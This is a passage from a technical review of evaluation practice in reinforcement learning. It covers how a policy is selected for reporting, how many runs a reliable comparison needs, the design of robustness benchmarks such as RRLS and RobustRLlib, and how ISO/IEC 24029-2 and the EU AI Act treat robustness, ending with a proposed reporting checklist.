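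On the Atari 100k benchmark, most papers reported performance at the end of training, but the paper on the CURL algorithm used a protocol that involved taking a maximum. This made CURL appear to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with CURL's protocol, its results were far above those reported for CURL.

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* compares three rules for choosing the policy. "Last" takes the final policy. "Train" takes the one with the best average over recent training episodes. "Validation" regularly tests the current policy on five separate episodes, at a cost of about 20% of the training effort, and keeps the best. The researchers trained PPO on seven control tasks and estimated the true return of every policy from 500 fixed starting states. They define the accuracy of a choice as

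$$\frac{\text{return of the chosen policy} - \text{lowest return in the run}}{\text{best return in the run} - \text{lowest return in the run}}.$$

For "validation", the best return includes the return the run could have reached if it had used the testing time for more training. In the example above, "last" has an accuracy of 0.25.

The study divided each task's training into three phases, which gave 21 cases. The median accuracy of "last" was at least 0.75 in 20 of them, so reporting the final policy usually does little harm, except in runs that have fallen well below their peak. Leaving out ties, "validation" chose a better policy than "last" in 66% of comparisons after slight degradation in performance, 95% after moderate degradation and 100% after severe degradation. "Train" was much closer to "last" than to "validation". The study covers only PPO, so the percentages may differ for other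 algorithms.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test average biases its score upward, just as taking a minimum biases a score downward. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test average has a standard error of 50 points, the highest average will typically be about 93 points too high. The reported score should therefore come from fresh episodes, like the 500 separate starts in this study, and a robustness score should also use fresh perturbations.

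Both "last" and "validation" can be fair, but a comparison is unfair when the methods being compared use different rules. "Last" measures what the algorithm produces if nobody intervenes, and "validation" measures what a developer who tests and selects could ship.

### The case against relying on benchmarks

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks cannot be the only evidence for an algorithm, because reliable rankings cost too much and do not explain why a method works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% contained benchmark experiments and only 35% contained experiments designed to explain an algorithm's behaviour. (The survey counted types of experiment, not seeds.)

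To measure how many runs a reliable comparison needs, they ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, enough to know the true averages almost exactly. They then drew samples of 10 to 1,000 runs and checked whether bootstrap intervals contained the true values for all the algorithms at once. When every task had equal weight, the intervals failed too often below about 100 runs, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption gives 50 for one version. They also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights suited it. With those weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one was clearly ahead on every task.

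These numbers seem to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found ten runs per game enough for valid intervals, because the two studies set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, with scores pooled over 26 games, and used summaries that resist extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be right together and used the mean because they wanted to include the lower tail. Even a valid interval may be too wide to distinguish two similar methods.

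There appears to be no direct published reply to Jordan and colleagues, but their claim about the computation required has clear limits. Ranking eight algorithms is much harder than making one planned comparison, which takes only about 16 runs per method to detect a difference of one standard deviation. Their results also show that clearly separated algorithms need fewer runs and that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which predates their paper, publishes the records of completed experiments so that researchers don't have to rerun every older method, although they still have to run the new one enough times.

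More runs do not address Jordan and colleagues' objection that a ranking explains nothing, or Voelcker and colleagues' question of what a benchmark represents. Reveron-Fonseca's experiment supports the objection. An agent with a memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so an agent that could count steps had an advantage. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free agent of the same size the current time step, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with a memory on new maps, so the original gap did not show that the task required memory. That gap was real, but more seeds would not have revealed its cause.

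That investigation took 188 training runs and about 30 hours on one laptop, which was possible only because the task was tiny. For larger systems, Jordan and colleagues suggest asking questions that a single run can answer, for example by pausing training, briefly changing one component and measuring the effect. They still consider benchmarks useful for checking that an idea works outside a small, controlled experiment.

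## What do common benchmarks and standards settle?

A public benchmark can fix the tasks, the perturbations and the scoring, so that different laboratories run the same test. Four public suites test robustness. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which adds delays, noise and other practical problems to DeepMind's Control Suite. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which mainly varies the mass and friction of simulated robots. Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, followed in 2025, and RobustRLlib, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, in October 2026.

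| Suite | What it perturbs | Algorithms in its published results | Training runs per algorithm and task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL | Timing, observations, actions, dynamics | 2 standard | 5 | Average return at the end of training |
| RRLS | Mass, friction, outside forces, actions | 1 standard, 4 robust | 10 | Worst-case and average return, scaled between two algorithms |
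| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | 10, including safe and multi-agent methods | – | Return |
| RobustRLlib | The same four, plus timing and the appearance of the scene | 6 standard, 17 robust | 5 (3 on two robot tasks) | Return, scaled between two fixed references |

None of these benchmarks has become the standard test. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024, since updated) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but young, with limited adoption. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), which introduces a competing suite, points out that the Real-World RL suite and RRLS imitate some difficulties of real applications on standard simulated robots but do not model the applications themselves.

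### Disturbances during training or only afterwards

In the Real-World RL suite, a policy is usually trained and tested under the same disturbance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues justify this by arguing that real systems have no separate training and test environments. They trained two standard algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each of four tasks and scored them by their average return over the last 100 episodes. The return fell as they delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps. Delaying the reward did much less harm, and on the easier tasks the return dropped noticeably only when the delay reached about 100 steps. These scores measure how well an algorithm learns under a delay, not how well an already trained policy performs when a delay is first introduced.

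Robust-Gymnasium supports both kinds of test and labels them "in-training" and "post-training". Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a running robot controlled by PPO. As the noise grew, performance fell faster when the noise was present only during testing. In another experiment, a safe-learning method called PCRPO did better when it trained and ran with a disturbance than with none. The choice of protocol can therefore change the conclusion, so a paper that reports "performance under noise" has to state which one it used.

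Robust-Gymnasium leaves most other choices to the user, who picks the task and decides what to disturb, how and how often. This flexibility helps an engineer who wants to imitate a particular machine, but it also means that two papers can both use Robust-Gymnasium and have no test in common. In one option, a large language model is given a description of the task and the robot's state and reward, and it chooses the false state that the policy sees. When Gu and colleagues tried this on the four-legged Ant, it did more damage than uniform noise from the same range. Repeating that test exactly also requires the same language model and the same instructions to it.

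### How RRLS turns ranges into a ranking

RRLS fixes more of the test. For each robot it lists which parameters vary and between which values, and it builds a set of test robots from an evenly spaced grid over those ranges. Zouitine and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for five million steps, then played five episodes per trained policy on every robot in the set. They compared TD3, a standard algorithm, with four robust methods:

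- domain randomisation, which varies the robot's parameters at random during training
- M2TD3, which trains against the parameters that an adversary expects to do most harm
- RARL, which trains against an adversary that pushes the robot
- NR-MDP, which trains against an adversary that partly overrides the policy's actions

The score is

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|},$$

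where $v$ is the method's worst-case or average return. TD3 therefore always scores 0. M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3, as it did on all five robots in the comparison. The averages over the five were:

| Method | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case performance, and domain randomisation has the best average performance. Each method does best on the quantity it trains for, so we have to decide which quantity matters before we can use the benchmark to judge which method is more robust. RARL beats TD3 in the worst case but does worse on average. The test also suits some methods better than others. For example, it changes mass and friction, while NR-MDP's adversary disturbs actions.

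The ranges also influence these results, and some of them are odd. The hopper's torso has a normal mass of 3.53, but the test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so every test uses a lighter torso than normal. Ant's front left leg has a normal mass of 0.04 and a range from 0.01 to 3.0. About 99% of that range is above the normal value, and the upper end is 75 times as heavy. An average over the grid is therefore mostly an average over robots with one very heavy leg, and a designer who expects small manufacturing errors would learn little from it.

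*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same ranges for these robots, because both papers took them from the work that introduced M2TD3. Sharing the ranges helps because the two papers' raw returns at least concern the same set of robots. However, it also means that both papers leave out a heavy torso for the hopper.

Scoring a method relative to another algorithm also makes the score depend on how well that algorithm was tuned. Suppose TD3's worst-case return of 500 counts as 0 and M2TD3's return of 1,000 counts as 1, so a new method with a return of 900 scores 0.8. If someone tunes M2TD3 better and it reaches 1,500, the new method's score drops to 0.4 even though the method hasn't changed. The Real-World RL suite has a similar measure called post-convergence instability, which is the percentage of later episodes whose return falls below the range reached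 by the best known algorithm. If that range starts at 780 and an algorithm falls below it in 20 of 100 episodes, its instability is 20%. If a better algorithm moves the start of the range to 880, the same 100 episodes may all fall short, which would make the instability 100%. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want old methods to look worse when a better one arrives, which is reasonable for tracking progress, but a reader comparing papers from different years needs to know the threshold used in each.

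A small gap between the reference scores also magnifies noise. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score is 1.0 with a spread of 3.32, so the variation between runs is more than three times the gap used to scale the score. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that such variation prevents firm conclusions, but the task counts for a fifth of every average and contributes about three-quarters of NR-MDP's average of −0.58. They also published the raw returns, so readers can leave the task out of the averages.

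Taking the lowest of many averages also biases the result downward. With ten values for each of three parameters, a test set contains 1,000 robots. If a policy had the same mean return on every robot and its returns had a standard deviation of 300, the lowest of its five-episode averages would typically be about 435 points below the true mean.

### What RobustRLlib found

RobustRLlib is the most complete attempt so far to test many methods in the same way. It has 273 perturbation configurations: 220 in the main comparison, 44 that isolate different kinds of disturbance on the hopper, and nine that apply several disturbances at once. The main comparison covers 14 robust algorithms and six standard ones. None of them faced all 220 configurations, because half are for online methods, which learn by acting, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The two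 halves have three robots in common, all of them legged, but otherwise use different tasks.

The robust methods' narrowing advantage, from 10.3 points to 5.1, is an advantage over the average standard algorithm. Chen, Hu and colleagues also compared methods with their own base algorithms wherever they had a match. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Advantage over the average standard method | Methods with a matched base |
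|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, trained on futures that a learned model generates | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

The last row has the largest advantage over the average standard method, but about three-quarters of it disappears when the comparison is with IQL, the standard algorithm that all three methods build on. The larger number is still relevant to someone choosing a finished algorithm, but the smaller one is the right guide for someone deciding whether to add a robust technique to an algorithm they already use, and for two of the five types the data are compatible with no gain. The intervals account for differences between training seeds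 but not for the choice of tasks, and two of the rows are based on a single method.

The results also show that a method can do best under disturbances it was not designed for. Among the online methods on the hopper, domain randomisation combined with SAC did best under changed dynamics, its intended use, and also under delays. ATLA-SA, which was designed for false observations, did best under those and under disturbed actions. The best offline methods varied with the kind of disturbance. An engineer who worries about delays and considers only methods designed for delays could therefore miss the best candidate. Li and colleagues found that robustness transferred poorly between types of perturbation in groups of cooperating agents, which is a good reason to test methods under the disturbance that matters instead of relying on what they were designed for.

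Two policies were equally good at opening the drawer (99.6%), but one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in 0%. The safer policy, SPiDR, was trained with the strain limit. The other, PPO with domain randomisation, was not, so nothing in its training discouraged strain. The figures come from three training runs and 128 episodes per condition, and all the conditions were outside the training ranges. They don't show how far the PPO policy went over the limit, because a policy that exceeded the budget of 20 by a single unit in every episode would also score 0%.

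In the battery task, the controller kept 95% of its performance under changed gravity and 33% under image blur. Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so a robot would lose points for inserting the battery by another route but keep nearly all of them if it followed the recording and missed the slot by a few millimetres. The study fine-tuned only one model, so the large difference between gravity and blur is a finding about that model. It does not measure how often the robot would fail to insert the battery.

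### Testing the benchmark

A benchmark's conclusions can depend on its own design, and RobustRLlib is documented well enough for a reader to check several of its choices.

Its references are fixed, unlike the changing ones in RRLS, but, as with the hopper and the lunar lander, a score of 100 represents different levels of skill on different tasks. Some upper references are ideal limits rather than the results of policies. One maze task uses the robot's physical speed limit, and the reaching arm task uses a distance of zero from the goal at every step, which no arm that starts elsewhere can achieve. A score of 90 could be mediocre on the lander and close to the best possible for the arm, but averages over tasks treat the two as equal.

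The severity levels have a similar weakness. On the three legged robots they are orderly, with each level 10 percentage points further from normal than the one before. On other tasks they are not:

| Task | Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Motor strength | 40% | 20% | 10% | 200% |
| Lunar lander | Gravity | 90%, 110% | 115% | 85% | 75%, 125% |
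| U-shaped maze | Attack on the actions | Oppose the action | Oppose movement towards the goal | The same, stronger | Rotate the action |
| Open maze | Attack on the actions | Oppose movement towards the goal | Rotate the action | Rotate it by 90 degrees | Oppose the action |

Doubling the arm's motor strength is a larger change from normal than cutting it to a tenth when measured by difference, but a much smaller one when measured by ratio. The lander's second and third levels are equally far from normal. Opposing the policy's action counts as the mildest attack in one maze and the most severe in the other. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that these attacks have no natural distance from normal conditions. If anyone had sorted the attacks by the damage they did, the sorting itself would make scores fall from level to level. The narrowing advantage of robust methods may well be real, since legged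 robots make up half of the tasks in each half of the comparison, but a plot for those robots alone would be better evidence than the pooled figure.

Training could also explain part of the narrowing. On the legged robots, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal in training, the same range as the mildest test level. At the other three levels, it faces conditions it did not train for. This can't explain the whole pattern, because domain randomisation is only one of the 14 robust methods.

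The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the legged robots, while those that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in the U-shaped maze and the racing game. If the designers had replaced the maze and the racing game with two more legged robots, SAC and its variants would probably have ranked higher.

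The results of tests that apply several disturbances at once depend strongly on the range chosen for each disturbance. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that changes in dynamics do the most harm. For Pusher, a robot arm that pushes an object, their reference settings include joint damping of up to 1,800 times its normal value, but sensor noise of only 12.5% of each reading's usual spread. With these settings, it would be surprising if the damping did less harm than the noise. The result fairly describes this combination of settings, but it does not establish that dynamics matter more than sensors for robot arms in general.

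None of this makes the benchmark a bad one. Most of these checks were possible because the paper lists every configuration and reference return. Chen, Hu and colleagues also say that their rankings depend on the task and the specific perturbation.

### What a standard and a law ask for

Benchmarks rank methods, but they don't show whether a particular system is acceptable, which is what a regulator or customer needs to know. The most relevant technical standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers the robustness of neural networks. Tjhay and colleagues tried to apply two of its properties to their program for managing a power grid.

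The first property is stability, or consistent output and performance when the input varies. A simple count of changed decisions treats every change as equally serious, so a second measure scores how similar the old and new decisions are. Half of the score compares the switching operations in the two decisions, and half compares the substations they affect. Suppose each decision makes two changes at the same substation, one change is identical in both, and the other is nearly the same and earns half credit. The operations then match by 75% and the substations by 100%, for a similarity of 87.5%. The simple count would treat this the same as a move to an unrelated part of the grid.

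The second property, reachability, is whether the system can end up in a particular state, here a grid failure. Tjhay and colleagues measure it by counting the steps the grid survives while their test programs corrupt the data. This is a sensible measure to report, but it cannot show that failure is unreachable, because a grid that survives every test episode could still black out under a fault the test did not include. Only a proof that covers all permitted faults could rule out a blackout.

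Tjhay and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the standard applies mainly to classification and regression and provides no performance metrics for these properties. They therefore had to choose the measures, faults and budgets themselves. For random faults, they assumed that a wrong or missing reading lasts six steps on average, or 30 minutes. For deliberate attacks, they capped each change at 10% because earlier research had found that the grid's own error checks cannot detect changes up to that size. Another tester could measure the same two properties with a 2% cap and get a much better result.

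The European Union's AI Act has legal force but is even less specific about measurement. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the life of a high-risk system. It calls for measures against manipulated training data, which in reinforcement learning is a perturbation during training; inputs designed to cause mistakes, which are attacks on observations; and flaws in the model. Tjhay and colleagues found no method in the Act for quantifying robustness or assessing resilience. They added that ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE were developing standards to fill the gap, so anyone preparing a system for approval should check what those bodies have published since.

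As Tjhay and colleagues describe them, the standard names properties and the law imposes a duty. Neither specifies which perturbations to use, what to measure or what result is good enough for a learned policy. A developer can use a benchmark score as part of the evidence, but no set score shows that the duty is met. The people responsible for the application have to set the required level, for example by deciding how many minutes of lost supply per year are tolerable and working back to a failure rate.

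### A minimum reporting list

Better reporting would solve some of these problems without agreement on a single benchmark. The evidence in this and earlier sections supports a short list of things that every robustness or resilience result should include:

- the exact version of the task and simulator, the length of a step, and the rule that ends an episode
- what the perturbation changes, in physical units where possible, with its range, its distribution and how often it changes
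- whether the perturbation acts during training, testing or both, and which conditions the policy trained on
- why the range is realistic, or a statement that it is a stress test
- the raw return under nominal conditions and at every perturbation level
- the number of training runs and of episodes per condition, with a separate score for each run
- the training budget, the effort spent on tuning, and the rule for choosing which saved policy to test
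- the source and value of every reference return in a normalised score
- for an attack, what the attacker can see and whether somebody tuned it against this policy
- for recovery, when the disturbance ended, the share of episodes that never recovered, and whether the policy's weights changed
- for any safety limit, how far the policy exceeded it as well as how often

Most of this fits in a page of text and one data file. In RobustRLlib's main comparison, five runs of each algorithm, tested for 20 episodes in each of 110 configurations, give 11,000 returns per algorithm, which fit in a small spreadsheet. Readers can use that file to calculate the worst case if they prefer it to the average, or to sort the conditions differently if they doubt the severity levels. Researchers may resist reporting the effort they spent on tuning, because few of them record it and it can make a result look less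 impressive. It belongs on the list because tuning alone can decide whether a robust method beats its base algorithm.

The list would not make every pair of papers comparable, but it would let a reader see which comparisons are valid:

| What two papers have in common | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|
| Task, perturbations, and protocol for training and testing | Returns at each level |
| Task, protocol and type of perturbation, but different ranges | Returns at the levels that both papers tested |
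| Task and training budget, but different perturbations | Nominal returns only |
| Base algorithm, but different tasks | Whether each method improved on that algorithm in its own test |
| Only the word "robust" | Nothing |

Even in the first row, the reader has to check that the difference is larger than the variation between training runs, which is why the list includes each run's score. The second row is probably the most useful in practice. Two papers that vary a hopper's torso mass over different ranges may both cover 80% to 120% of the normal mass. Readers can then compare the results over that shared range, even though neither paper planned it, but only if both publish the return at each setting and not just an average over their own range.
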